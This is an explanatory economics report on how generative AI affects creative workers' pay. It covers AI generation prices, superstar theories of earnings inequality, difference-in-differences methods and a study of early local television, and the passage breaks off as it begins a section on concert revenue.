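# Generative AI and the Earnings of Creative Workers: Stars, Freelancers and the Long Tail

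## How creative workers are paid, and what generative AI made cheap

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video from a written request, called a prompt. It reached a mass audience in 2022, when the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out within a month of each other and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November. Song generators such as Suno followed. A first draft of a logo or an article, which used to take a person hours or days, now takes minutes and costs cents.

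Creative workers have always earned unequally. A few stars collect a large part of the money, while freelancers live from job to job. The long tail consists of the many works and creators that each sell little, and economists still disagree about how much digital distribution helped it. Generative AI's effect on each group depends largely on how much buyers care who made a work and whether its maker sells it once or many times.

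### Commodity creative work

Commodity creative work is text, images or music that buyers judge by specification and price. They care little who made it, and most never learn the author's name. A web designer who needs a picture of a woman at a laptop in a bright office, for example, will take any stock photograph that fits the space and the budget. Other examples are the description of a kettle in an online shop and the background music in a training video.

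Generative AI often makes only part of an occupation's work cheap. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, uses "commodified" for narrow, repetitive tasks that a client can describe clearly and compare easily, such as translating a document, drafting a press release or designing a basic logo. A legal translator also translates documents, but the client is paying for knowledge of the terminology and the consequences of a wrong phrase. Pay customs reflect this difference. Mediabistro, a jobs site for media workers, recommends per-word pricing for "commoditized content" and project or hourly pricing for writing that needs research.

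A novelist self-publishing a thriller may want only the cover the genre expects, with a dark street and a large title, and will compare designers on price. A literary publisher may want a particular designer whose style readers recognise. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), based on answers from more than 1,100 members about their work in 2025, gives a median price of $350 for a cover and a mean of $431. The gap suggests that a minority of designers charge much more than the rest.

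### Hired work and copied work

Creators make hired work to order for one client, for a fee. They make copied work once, then sell or stream it to many buyers. This distinction is separate from whether the work is a commodity. Product copy is usually hired work and a stock photograph is copied work, but both are commodities.

| | Hired work | Copied work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Product descriptions for one shop, for a fee per word | A novel, for a royalty on each copy |
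| Images | A logo for one bakery, for a fee per project | A stock photograph, for a licence payment per download |
| Music | A score for one advertisement, for a fee | A recorded song, for a share of a streaming pool |

Clients on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, post jobs at a fixed price or an hourly rate and freelancers bid for them, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* However the fee is set, the hours a creator can work limit their earnings. Writers of articles in the Editorial Freelancers Association's survey charged $70 to $100 an hour and produced one to three 250-word pages an hour. A writer who bills 1,500 hours a year at $100 grosses $150,000, and can gross more only by raising the rate or hiring help.

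Copied work has no such ceiling, because one work can serve many buyers at little extra cost, which economists call joint consumption. Creators are paid for copied work in several ways. A licence is permission to use a work on stated terms, and a stock photographer receives a small payment each time a customer licenses an image. A royalty is a percentage or a fixed sum per copy sold. Publishers often pay novelists an advance, a lump sum that the royalties must cover before the author receives anything more. Newsletter subscribers pay the writer every month, whether or not they open each issue.

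Streaming services also charge a subscription, but they typically put part of the revenue into a pool and divide it by plays, so one musician's income depends on how often people play other musicians' tracks. If a service sets aside $1 million for a month in which listeners play 250 million tracks, each play earns 0.4 cents. If plays rise to 300 million and the pool does not grow, each play earns a third of a cent, and a musician whose plays have not changed loses a sixth of their income from the service.

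Some work is hired work for one person and copied work for another. A ghostwriter takes a fee for a novel and has no further claim on it, while the person named on the cover collects royalties for years.

### What a logo, an article, a song and a novel cost in 2026

AI companies charge for output in tokens, the small units in which their models generate text and images. In late 2026 OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens for images from GPT-Image-2.6. The sample estimate in its developer guide is 823 tokens per image, or about 2.5 cents, so a bakery that generates a hundred candidate logos spends about $2.50. For a small extra text charge, the model can also deliver a logo as an SVG file, whose shapes and colours a designer can edit. DesignRush's *How Much Should You Spend on a Logo Design in 2026?* puts a freelance logo at $100 to $2,000, and Fiverr's *How Much Does It Cost to Hire a Brand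 Designer?* gives about $63 to over $2,000 for brand designers. Both companies make their money from people looking for designers, so their ranges are only rough guides. The price gap nearly closes at the very bottom of the market, where international freelancers on the platforms will draw a logo for a few dollars, according to the comparison page *Logo Design Costs*.

Three words make roughly four tokens, so a 1,000-word article takes about 1,300 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, one of the strongest on sale, at $40 per million output tokens, or about five cents for the article. OpenAI's text prices in autumn 2026 ran from $0.50 per million for GPT-6 Luna to $50 for GPT-6 Astra, or from less than a tenth of a cent to seven cents an article. Many models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the companies bill for it. Ten thousand such tokens would add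 40 cents on Fable. Freelancers in the Editorial Freelancers Association's survey charged 25 to 45 cents a word for articles, or $250 to $450 for 1,000 words. Mediabistro cites a higher average for copywriters, about 70 cents a word in a 2026 survey by the training company AWAI, and puts content mills, which buy cheap text in bulk, below 10 cents.

A company's policy can affect the price of an AI-generated song as much as its technology does. In April 2026 Suno sold its Pro plan for $8 a month on yearly billing, with up to 500 songs and the right to use them commercially, or 1.6 cents a song. On September 3 it limited Pro subscribers to 20 downloads a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. A downloaded song now costs 40 to 50 cents, at least 25 times as much. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*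 (2026) says the limit is meant to hinder "bad actors" who export music in bulk, and confirms that paying subscribers keep commercial rights in what they download. Six days after the limits began, Suno released new models developed with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, which its chief executive announced in *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026).

Composers negotiate their fees privately, and a jingle is a very different job from a film theme, so any typical fee for a human song would be a guess. As a yardstick, an eight-hour day at $50 an hour, the rate cover designers reported to the Editorial Freelancers Association, comes to $400, or 800 to 1,000 times the price of a Suno download.

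Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, calculated the cost of generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel. Raw text cost $3. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one author's collected books, brought the total to between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. They estimated that the median was about 0.3 percent of what the trained writers in their study would charge, which implies a human price of around $27,000. The Editorial Freelancers Association's rates are roughly in line with this. Ghostwritten fiction is listed at 25 to 50 cents a word, or $25,000 to $50,000 for a book of that length, and fiction under work-for-hire contracts, in which the client owns the text, at $13,500 to $20,000. The $81 is a 2025 price for a service that OpenAI has since closed to new customers. It also doesn't cover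 a finished book, because the study tested excerpts of at most 450 words and left out the labour of turning raw output into a coherent novel.

The prices above cover only generation, which has become nearly free. They leave out the work of writing the prompt, choosing among the results, correcting them and finding a buyer. If an editor paid $50 an hour spends two hours repairing an article generated for five cents, the editing costs $100, or two thousand times as much as the text.

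### Measuring who gets what

The usual measure of inequality at the top is the top share, the fraction of all earnings that goes to a group such as the top 1 percent of earners. In many markets with stars, high earnings roughly follow a power law, in which case a single number determines the top share.

In a power law, the fraction p of people who earn more than an amount x is

p = (x/m)^(−z)

where m is the income at which the pattern begins and z is the exponent. With z = 2, each doubling of x leaves a quarter as many people above it. With z = 1.2 it leaves 44 percent as many, so very high earners are far more common. The part of all income that goes to the people above x works out as (x/m)^(−(z−1)). Combining the two expressions removes x and m, and the top fraction p receives

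p^(1−1/z)

of the total. Newman derives this result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, writing α for z + 1.

| Exponent z | Share of the top 1 percent | Share of the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

A lower exponent means that top earners receive a larger share of income. The formula works only when z is above 1. At 1 or below, the average has no stable value, and the total depends on how much the largest earner happens to make.

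Few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, so the formula usually applies only to the tail, the people above m. If the best-paid tenth of writers earn 60 percent of all writers' income and their earnings follow a power law with z = 2, the top 1 percent of all writers, who are the top tenth of that tail, get 32 percent of the 60, or 19 percent of the total. Estimates of z are also somewhat uncertain. Newman's exponent for American bestsellers, equivalent to z of about 2.5, is based on books that sold more than two million copies and covers little more than a tenfold range of sales. Other skewed distributions, such as the log-normal, can look much the same over a range that short.

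The share of income going to top earners can rise even while their incomes fall. Suppose a hundred musicians together earn $1 million, and the most successful earns $100,000, or 10 percent. If cheap music then cuts the total to $600,000 and the star's income to $90,000, the star's share rises to 15 percent. The average income of the other 99 falls from about $9,100 to about $5,200.

New entrants can change the top 1 percent's share of earnings without changing anyone else's income. In a market of 1,000 authors, the top 1 percent is ten people. If 9,000 newcomers arrive and sell almost nothing, the top 1 percent becomes 100 people, and its share jumps although every established author earns what they did before. Generative AI makes entry easier, so it matters whether a study follows the top 1 percent, the top ten, or a fixed group of creators who were already active before generative AI arrived.

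### Difference-in-differences

Earnings rise and fall for many reasons, and a drop after ChatGPT's release might have come from a weak economy. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose copywriters and video editors on a freelance platform have these average monthly earnings before and after a text generator comes out:

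| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | $1,000 | $900 | −$100 |
| Video editors | $1,200 | $1,260 | +$60 |

Copywriters' earnings fell by $100 a month. Video editors, whose work a text generator barely affects, gained $60 for other reasons, and the method assumes that copywriters would have gained as much without the text generator. The estimated effect is therefore −100 − 60 = −$160 a month. In percentages, copywriters lost 10% and video editors gained 5%, so the estimated effect is −15 percentage points, or −$150 a month. The two estimates differ because the groups started from different earnings levels, so assuming equal growth in dollars is not the same as assuming equal growth in percent.

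Researchers writing for Brookings applied this design to Upwork. They compared occupations such as copyediting and graphic design with others, such as data entry and video editing, where they expected the early tools to have little direct effect. The image generators and ChatGPT came out months apart and affected different occupations, so the researchers could run the comparison twice, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the results.

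The assumption fails if the two groups' earnings were already following different trends. If copywriters' earnings had been falling by $40 in each period of the same length before the release, they would have fallen to $960 without the generator. The generator would then have cost copywriters only $60, but the method would still give an estimate of $160. Researchers check for this by plotting both groups' earnings over many earlier months. Parallel lines before the release are reassuring, but they don't prove that the lines would have stayed parallel afterward.

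Spillovers into the comparison group can bias the estimate in either direction. If copywriters who lose work start bidding for video jobs, and video editors earn only $1,220 as a result, the editors' gain shrinks to $20 and the estimate to −$120, which understates the loss. If clients instead use their savings on copy to buy more video, the editors gain more than they otherwise would and the method overstates the loss. If generative AI lowers earnings equally in both groups, the estimate is zero, however large the loss.

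## Why small differences in talent become large differences in earnings

The standard explanation for very unequal earnings among creators comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Rosen observed that top performers earn far more than second-tier performers, although most customers would struggle to notice much difference between them. In 2001, for example, U2 earned $69 million and Aerosmith $25 million, according to *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002), but few listeners would call U2 almost three times as good.

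Rosen combined two causes. The first is imperfect substitution, meaning that several mediocre works can't replace one excellent work. Rosen wrote that hearing a string of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance", and most people would pay more than 10 percent extra for a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives. The second is joint consumption, in which many people can enjoy the same performance, so a slightly better performer can take customers from everyone else.

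### What buyers pay for quality

Buyers in Rosen's model care about the total quality they consume, which is the number of units they buy times the quality of each. A unit might be a novel, an album or an evening at the theatre. Each unit has a price, p, and also takes time, and a dull film lasts as long as a gripping one. Let s be the value of that time to the buyer and z the quality of the work (this z has nothing to do with the power-law exponent). One unit costs the buyer p + s in all, so the full price of a unit of quality is

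v = (p + s)/z

Rosen starts with buyers who all have the same s. Every seller who has customers must then offer the same v, because buyers would desert anyone who charged more for quality. Rearranging gives the price of a work of quality z:

p(z) = vz − s

Suppose v = 1 and s = 0.5. A work of quality 1 then sells for 0.5 and a work of quality 2 for 1.5, so twice the quality sells for three times the price. Buyers are indifferent between two works of quality 1 and one work of quality 2. The two works take 1 in money and 1 in time, and the single work takes 1.5 in money and 0.5 in time. A work of quality 0.5 sells for nothing, and nobody would take a work of lower quality even for free, because it isn't worth the time.

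In this model, lesser performances are imperfect substitutes for better ones only because of the time cost, s. If s were zero, price would be proportional to quality, and two mediocre evenings would be as good as one excellent evening at the same total price. Schulze, in *Superstars*, calls this use of the time cost a convenient modelling trick and objects that Rosen assumed the preference for one great performance over several lesser ones without explaining it.

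### What sellers earn

A seller of talent q chooses an audience of size m to make earnings as large as possible:

earnings = p × m − C(m)

C(m) is the cost of serving that audience, including the performer's own effort. Each seller is a small part of the market and takes v as given. Quality can depend on audience size as well as talent. For example, a string quartet sounds worse in a football stadium than in a concert hall. Recordings, books and films don't get worse as their audience grows, so their quality equals talent and their price is vq − s.

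To finish the illustration, let the cost be m²/2, which means that each extra buyer costs more to reach than the one before. The seller adds buyers until the last one costs as much as the price, which happens at m = vq − s. Receipts are then (vq − s)², costs are half of that, and the seller keeps

(vq − s)²/2

With v = 1 and s = 0.5 again:

| Talent | Price | Audience | Receipts | Cost | Earnings |
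|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

A seller with 10 percent more talent earns 44 percent more, and a seller with twice the talent earns nine times as much. Earnings are convex in talent, so each step in talent adds more money than the last. This is because a small improvement raises the price of every copy, and a more talented seller has more copies to sell. At talent 2 the audience is three times as large as at talent 1, so the same small improvement adds three times as much to earnings.

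Earnings curve upward with talent whatever the cost function. For an audience of a fixed size, earnings rise in a straight line with talent, and the line is steeper for a larger audience. A seller who can choose the size of the audience picks the highest line at their level of talent, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward.

Removing one cause at a time shows how much each contributes. Without joint consumption, everyone has an audience of the same size and only the price varies. Without imperfect substitution, s is zero. The table compares receipts, which in this example rise in the same proportion as earnings.

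| | Talent 1.1 compared with 1 | Talent 2 compared with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 10% more | 2 times |
| Imperfect substitution only | 20% more | 3 times |
| Joint consumption only | 21% more | 4 times |
| Both | 44% more | 9 times |

Imperfect substitution alone makes pay rise faster than talent, but in a straight line. Joint consumption makes the line curve upward. The two effects multiply because the better seller charges a higher price to a larger audience.

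### When copies become cheaper

Television and videotape lowered the cost of reaching an audience. Suppose a new technology halves that cost for an audience of any size. If v stayed at 1, everyone's earnings would double. But sellers respond by seeking larger audiences, and the extra supply pushes v down. Say it falls to 0.8. The earnings of the seller of talent 2 still rise, from 1.125 to 1.21, but those of the seller of talent 1 fall from 0.125 to 0.09. A seller of talent 0.6, who used to earn a little, can no longer find buyers at any price.

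Clement summarises a different model, by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, that produces a similar sequence. In this model, cheaper reproduction at first raises all entertainers' pay at the same rate. Further improvements in reproduction crowd out the least efficient entertainers, and eventually the star captures the whole market.

If copies cost nothing to make, the best performer can serve everyone, and competition from the runner-up limits the price they can charge. Suppose an album takes $5 worth of the listener's time, the runner-up would give copies away, and the star is 10 percent better. Buyers will pay the star up to 50 cents rather than switch, so ten million buyers would bring in up to $5 million. Buyers must be able to perceive the difference in quality, as Schulze points out, but it can be small because a large market multiplies its effect on earnings.

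The gap in talent can also be too small or too large for a star to be both rich and universally popular, according to *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005). If several performers are tied as the most talented, one of them still serves the whole market, because the average cost of a recording falls as more copies are sold. Competition from the others holds the price down to average cost, so the winner earns no more than the poorest rival could earn outside the arts. A performer who is far better than anyone else is a monopolist, and may earn most by charging a high price to a few buyers.

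Lex Borghans and Loek Groot raised a more basic objection in 1998, which Adler retells with two artists and two buyers. Each buyer would pay $1 for artist A's work and $2 for artist B's. If neither artist can make copies, A sells to one buyer for $1 and B sells to the other for $2. If both can make copies for free and B charges each buyer $1.50, A can win both buyers by charging 25 cents. B therefore has to lower the price to $1, and two sales at $1 bring in the same $2 as before, so copying alone does not raise the star's earnings.

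B's income doesn't rise here largely because there are as many artists as buyers. With two artists and a hundred buyers, it would go from $2 to $100. But copying can concentrate earnings even when it doesn't raise the star's income. In the original example, B's share of all earnings rises from two-thirds to the whole, because A is left with nothing.

Real markets have many more stars than the limiting case allows. Schulze attributes this to differences in taste and a love of variety, which Rosen left out by defining each market very narrowly. Rising costs have a similar effect in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012), where each additional unit costs a seller more to produce, so even a seller of much higher quality supplies only a small percentage of the market. Perri also assumes an ample supply of people at the lowest level of quality, reasoning that anyone can put together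 a band that sounds like many others.

### Buyers who value their time differently

Rosen expected stars to benefit from differences in how much buyers value their time. Buyers whose time is most valuable gain the most from choosing a few excellent works over many lesser ones. Their bidding would make prices, as well as earnings, rise more and more steeply with quality.

Champarnaud (2011), in *Prices for superstars can flatten out*, argued that the curve can bend the other way. Buyers in that paper differ in connoisseurship. Novices need more time to find and judge a work, so their s is higher. A buyer's preferred quality satisfies the condition that the slope of the price curve equals the full price of quality, (p + s)/z. This can be rewritten as

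s = z × (slope of the price curve at z) − p(z)

The right-hand side grows with z if the curve bends upward and shrinks if it bends downward. So when the curve bends upward, novices buy the stars' work and connoisseurs buy work by cheaper artists. When it bends downward, connoisseurs buy from the most talented artists, and prices flatten out at the top. Champarnaud's example is the market for prints, where Picasso, Dalí and Miró sold large numbers to connoisseurs at prices that were low for artists of their reputation.

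Champarnaud's argument has a gap because it tests the buyer's choice of quality while holding the number of units fixed, but buyers in Rosen's model choose both. They look for the lowest full price of quality, and on a downward-bending curve the first-order condition holds where that price is higher than at nearby qualities. Suppose the curve is p = 2√z − 1 and a buyer has s = 0.2. The condition holds at quality 0.64, where the full price of quality is 1.25. The full price is 1.11 at quality 0.36 and 1.20 at quality 1, so the buyer does better by moving in either direction.

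Prices can rise more and more slowly with quality when buyers need a fixed number of units. A couple hires one wedding photographer and cannot make up for poor pictures by hiring a second mediocre one. If each improvement in quality matters less to them than the last, the extra amount they will pay for it also shrinks. So prices need not be convex in quality, though Rosen was right about the buyers he described.

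Earnings from copied work can be convex in talent even when prices are not. With the price curve p = 2√z − 1 and the same cost of m²/2, a seller of talent 1 charges 1 and earns 0.5, while a seller of talent 4 charges 3 and earns 4.5. Four times the talent triples the price and multiplies earnings by nine.

### Stars who are no better than their rivals

In Rosen's model, stars must be at least slightly better than their competitors, but Adler argued in a 1985 article that they need not be better at all. Enjoyment of art grows with knowledge of it. People acquire that knowledge by experiencing the work, talking about it with friends and reading about it, and the last two are easier when the artist is popular. For example, someone reading a novel that everyone else is reading can discuss it at lunch, which is not possible with an equally good novel that nobody else has heard of.

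A star can emerge from a group of equally talented artists. Consumers first pick artists at random, and one artist ends up with a few more followers than the rest. That small lead makes the artist slightly more attractive to the next consumer, so the lead snowballs. Artists can also try to buy the initial advantage. Some authors order copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list, and some musicians have paid disc jockeys to play their records.

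In Rosen's theory, a newcomer as good as the star can win the audience by charging slightly less. In Adler's, the star keeps the audience because a lower price does not make up for losing an artist buyers can discuss with others. Audiences also tend to conclude that unpopular artists deserve their obscurity. Few listeners know a star's work and an obscure artist's work equally well, so fair comparisons are rare.

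Borghans and Groot doubted that luck could leave any artist rich, because everyone with a chance of stardom would spend money on promotion until the prize was used up. Adler replied that when there are many contenders, each has a small chance of winning and so spends little. If a thousand equally talented singers compete for a prize of $1 million, each will spend at most $1,000, and the winner keeps at least $999,000. This explains how a star can still get rich, but the singers together could spend as much on promotion as the prize is worth.

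William Hamlen used the harmonic richness of singers' voices to measure the talent of 115 singers who recorded between 1955 and 1987. Singers with richer voices sold more records, but their sales differed much less than their voices did, the opposite of what Rosen's theory predicts. Schulze objects that voice is a poor measure of talent in popular music, where lyrics, charm and stage shows matter too, and gives Bob Dylan as an example.

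Kee Chung and Raymond Cox counted the gold records awarded between 1958 and 1989. Among performers with at least one, the share with exactly i gold records was close to 1/(i(i + 1)), so about half had one, a sixth had two, and a tenth had ten or more. The same pattern arises without any differences in talent if each new buyer usually chooses a record with a probability proportional to the number of people who already own it, and occasionally picks one nobody has bought. Chung and Cox concluded that luck alone can produce stars. But Schulze notes that the pattern would also appear if buyers chose the records they thought best and differed somewhat in taste.

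The Queen Elisabeth piano competition resembles an experiment because its organisers assign the order of performance at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order affects who does well. Pianists who do well then have more successful careers, so part of their later success is due to the random order. Adler suggests that the result gives listeners a focal point, an artist they can expect others to be following. Another possible explanation is that winning brings engagements and publicity, which would help a career even if listeners did not care how popular an artist was.

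Sport has better measures of ability than the arts. A study of Italian football by Claudio Lucifora and Rob Simmons found that players' incomes were more unequal than their talent, which fits both Rosen's and Adler's theories. In the arts, it remains hard to choose between the two theories because talent has no reliable measure, as Champarnaud (2020) observes in *Superstars*. Experiments that run the same music market several times with different early listeners avoid part of this problem.

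### Young performers and proven ones

Neither Rosen nor Adler says much about careers. In MacDonald's *The Economics of Rising Stars* (1988), a performance is either good or bad, and performers differ only in how often they give a good one. Nobody knows a newcomer's odds of giving a good performance, so audiences judge performers by their record so far.

Suppose half of all newcomers give a good show 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. A newcomer's first show then has a 60 percent chance of being good. After one good show, the probability that the performer is one of the more reliable half rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance that the next show will be good also rises to 75 percent. After a bad show, the chance that the next one will be good falls to 37.5 percent. Performers with a good first review therefore draw larger audiences at higher prices, while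 those with a bad one leave for other work.

Only young people enter such an occupation. They accept much lower earnings than they could get elsewhere because a few of them will succeed and earn a great deal. Earnings at any moment are therefore skewed, with many poorly paid newcomers and a few well-paid survivors.

Economists disagree about whether too many people try for stardom. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that the incomes of stars attract people to careers in which most of them will fail, and that the government should limit those incomes. Rosen answered that people learn their odds quickly and quit. Many artists also value the work for its own sake, a benefit Adler calls psychic income, and this may keep them working even when they earn little. Low earnings are therefore weak evidence that artists have misjudged their prospects.

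### Matching talent to projects, and the cost of finding it

Rosen's stars earn more by serving more buyers, but a film composer can earn a very large fee while working for one client at a time. Assignment models, in which each worker goes to one project and projects differ in size, explain why. Marko Terviö developed one in 2008 to study the pay of chief executives, and *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes it.

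In Terviö's model, the value of a match is the worker's ability times the size of the project, so total value is highest when the best worker is on the largest project. For example, three composers might have abilities of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and three films might earn $1 million, $10 million and $100 million with the weakest composer. The largest film would gain $1 million by hiring the best composer instead of the second best, while the middle film would gain only $100,000. The largest film will therefore outbid the middle one, and the best composer's fee will be between $100,000 and $1 million higher than the second composer's. The second composer's fee will be only $10,000 to $100,000 higher than the third's, although the difference in ability is the same.

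When there are many composers and films, closely spaced in ability and size, the range of possible pay shrinks to a single figure. Each step up the ranking raises pay by the gain in ability times the size of the project at that rank. A worker's pay therefore depends on the abilities and project sizes of everyone ranked lower, and changes higher up don't affect it.

In the assignment model, employers know how able everyone is. Terviö dropped this assumption in a second paper, in 2009, and found that performers can earn a lot without being especially good. In Autor's illustration, which uses film stars, talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody knows an actor's talent until the actor appears in a film. Each film costs $4 million plus the star's fee, and its quality equals the star's talent. After the first film, everyone knows how good the actor is, and the actor can make up to 15 more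 films.

A film with a newcomer has an expected quality of 50, so studios will cast one only if each point of quality brings in $80,000, which covers the $4 million cost (50 × $80,000). At that price, any actor who scores at least 50 keeps working, because a newcomer would be no better on average. An actor of talent 55 earns $400,000 a film, although 45 percent of the people who have never had a part would be better. Trying them out costs money, and a studio that discovers a great actor cannot recover that money, because its competitors see the same film and bid for the same person.

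Autor then supposes that newcomers can pay $1.5 million for their first part. In that case, studios can afford to try many more of them and be choosier about whom they keep.

| | Newcomers can't pay for a part | Newcomers pay $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest talent that keeps working | 50 | 80 |
| Average quality of films | 72 | 80 |
| Price per point of quality | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Fee per film for an actor of talent 100 | $4 million | $1 million |
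| Average earnings in the 15 later films | $30 million | $7.5 million |

The best actor is equally talented in both cases but earns four times as much when talent is hard to discover. Autor concludes that finding talent is costly and that talent itself is not fundamentally scarce.

The example is deliberately simple, and it applies to some arts better than others. Trying out new talent on a feature film is very expensive. A writer can post a short story for free, but somebody must still spend time reading it, and Autor counts attention among the resources needed to discover talent. Mediocre workers should be safest in their jobs where trying out newcomers is expensive and the results are public.

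### Creative jobs without joint consumption

Many creative workers, such as copyeditors, translators, ghostwriters, logo designers, portrait painters and wedding photographers, cannot enlarge their audience in Rosen's sense. They do hired work, so their m has a ceiling in the model. The better ones still charge more, and imperfect substitution can make their fees rise faster than their talent, but they do not also gain a larger market. In the illustration above, twice the talent then brings three times the receipts instead of nine.

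Freelancers with high platform ratings still face this limit. Good reviews work much like a good first performance in MacDonald's model, because they reduce the client's risk and the client will pay more. Reviews may also snowball, as in Adler's theory, since each job brings another review and the reviews bring more jobs. But once a designer's calendar is full, the next client has to hire someone else, whereas a popular songwriter never has to turn away a listener. A highly rated freelancer is therefore well paid and has few idle hours, but is not a superstar in Rosen's sense. Some freelancers get round the limit by opening a studio and selling other people's work under their own name, which succeeds only as long as clients accept the substitute.

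Hired creative work can pay very well when the client sells many copies of the product. Suppose a better cover raises a book's sales by 1 percent and the publisher makes $5 a copy. The better cover is worth $25,000 for a book that would otherwise sell 500,000 copies, but only $15 for a self-published novel that would sell 300. As in the assignment model, the best cover designers can therefore charge large publishers high fees, but very few covers are for books that sell so many copies.

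Work that can be copied does not always produce star incomes either. Stock photographs have joint consumption but lack imperfect substitution, because a web designer gains nothing from a picture better than the page requires. Buyers also do not care how popular the photographer is, just as customers in Adler's example choose a plumber without caring how many other people use that plumber. When many photographers can supply an adequate picture, competition pushes the price toward the cost of another copy, and the most talented can charge no more than the others.

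## What television and digital distribution did to creators' earnings

Rosen predicted that cheaper access to large audiences would make the best performers richer and drive some of the others out. The economist Felix Koenig provided the closest test of this by studying the arrival of local television in the United States.

### A television station as a bigger stage

Before television, a successful entertainer usually played to a few hundred people at a time. The first stations, in the 1940s, could reach tens of thousands of households. They had to make most of their own programmes, because recordings looked poor and stations had few ways to send each other live shows. Performers in a city that got a station could therefore reach a much larger local audience. The organist Korla Pandit, for example, became a Los Angeles celebrity by playing exotic music in a jewelled turban on KTLA.

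*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) uses difference-in-differences to compare places with and without television stations. The data come from the censuses of 1940 to 1970 and cover actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. Census records cap very high wages, so Koenig mainly counted the entertainers whose wages reached the top 1 percent of all American earners, and divided that count by a fixed number of entertainers. Dividing by the current number would have raised the stars' share whenever weaker performers left the profession, even if no star earned more.

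The comparison would mislead if stations went to cities where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population. In 1948 it found that an error in its model of how signals travel had let neighbouring stations interfere with each other, so it froze new licences for four years. Places next in line missed out by accident, and the number of highly paid entertainers there did not change unusually. In cities that got stations, the number of highly paid doctors, engineers and managers did not change unusually either, so a general local boom is an unlikely explanation.

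Koenig estimated that each local station raised the share of entertainers in the national top 1 percent by 4.1 percentage points, from a base of about 4.5. The effects at other pay levels come from the December 2021 working paper:

| Position in the national wage distribution | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers |
|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, but the margin of error includes zero |
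| 90th to 95th percentile | Smaller rise |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom quarter | Rose |

Pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20 percent, with a margin of error from 5 to 35 percent. The top 1 percent's share of all entertainers' income rose by 57 percent, and the top 10 percent's share rose by about 26 percent. These two estimates are less certain because Koenig had to assume that top incomes followed a power law.

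Places that could receive a television signal lost about 13 percent of their entertainment jobs, with a wide margin of error of about 1 to 22 percent. Signals reached beyond the cities where stations filmed, so some towns lost part of their audience without gaining any filming. Koenig also collected the accounts of more than 4,000 county fairs. Spending fell by about 5 percent where television arrived. Grandstand shows lost revenue, while sales of candy and rides held up.

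Television mostly enlarged the audiences of people who were already doing well. Koenig traced 59 television stars of 1949 back to the 1940 census and found that about 60 percent had been in the top tenth of earners before they appeared on screen. Few entertainers moved to cities with stations, and migration could explain at most a quarter of television's effect on top earnings.

### Who kept the money, and how long it lasted

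Television brought stars much higher pay only where several stations competed for them. Koenig finds that the share of entertainers in the national top 1 percent of earners rose by about 10 percentage points in places with more than one station, though this estimate is imprecise, and hardly rose in places with only one. A single station could reach just as many viewers, but it had no reason to pay entertainers much more than the local theatre did.

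Stars received only part of the gain from television. In a February 2021 draft, Koenig estimated that the audience of the largest local shows nearly tripled and their revenue doubled, while top pay rose by about a fifth.

The gains in these cities ended when filming moved away. The first practical videotape recorder appeared at a trade fair in 1956, and stations immediately ordered more than 70. Recorded shows could now compete with live ones, and production concentrated in Los Angeles and New York. By 1969 the advantage of cities with early stations had disappeared, while top pay grew quickly in the new national centres. Pandit tried to become a national star, failed, and went back to teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

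This reversal makes it hard to attribute the results to lasting differences between cities. However, the estimates of top pay rely heavily on 1949, when 62 stations were on the air. The census took place only once a decade, and only the 1950 census, which recorded wages for 1949, fell in the period of local filming.

Some of Koenig's estimates changed between drafts. The top 1 percent's share of entertainers' income roughly doubled in a 2019 draft but rose 57 percent in the published appendix. Estimated growth in star audiences fell from nearly fourfold in a June 2020 draft to nearly threefold by February 2021. The effect between the 95th and 99th percentiles was a tenth of the effect at the very top in the February 2021 draft, and half of it in December. The estimates of a doubling of entertainers in the national top 1 percent and a 13 percent fall in jobs hardly changed.

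In the February 2021 draft, Koenig also attributed about two-thirds of the growth in stars' incomes from 1939 to 2010 to larger audiences, but the arithmetic is wrong. Koenig had estimated that a star's pay rises by 0.17 percent when the audience grows by 1 percent. Audiences grew about 200-fold, and Koenig multiplied 200 by 0.17 to get a 34-fold rise in pay. The correct figure is 200 to the power 0.17, or about 2.5-fold, while actual top pay rose about 50-fold. The December 2021 version omits the calculation. Television clearly raised top pay in these cities, but the study doesn't show how much of today's star incomes comes from audience size.

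### Concert revenue and cheap recordings

The economist Alan Krueger studied live music using box-office reports that the trade publication Pollstar collects. The table's 1982 and 2003 figures come from his work with Marie Connolly, as quoted by Econlib (2007). The 1987 and 2017 figures come from Krueger (2018), *The Economics of the International Live Music Business*.

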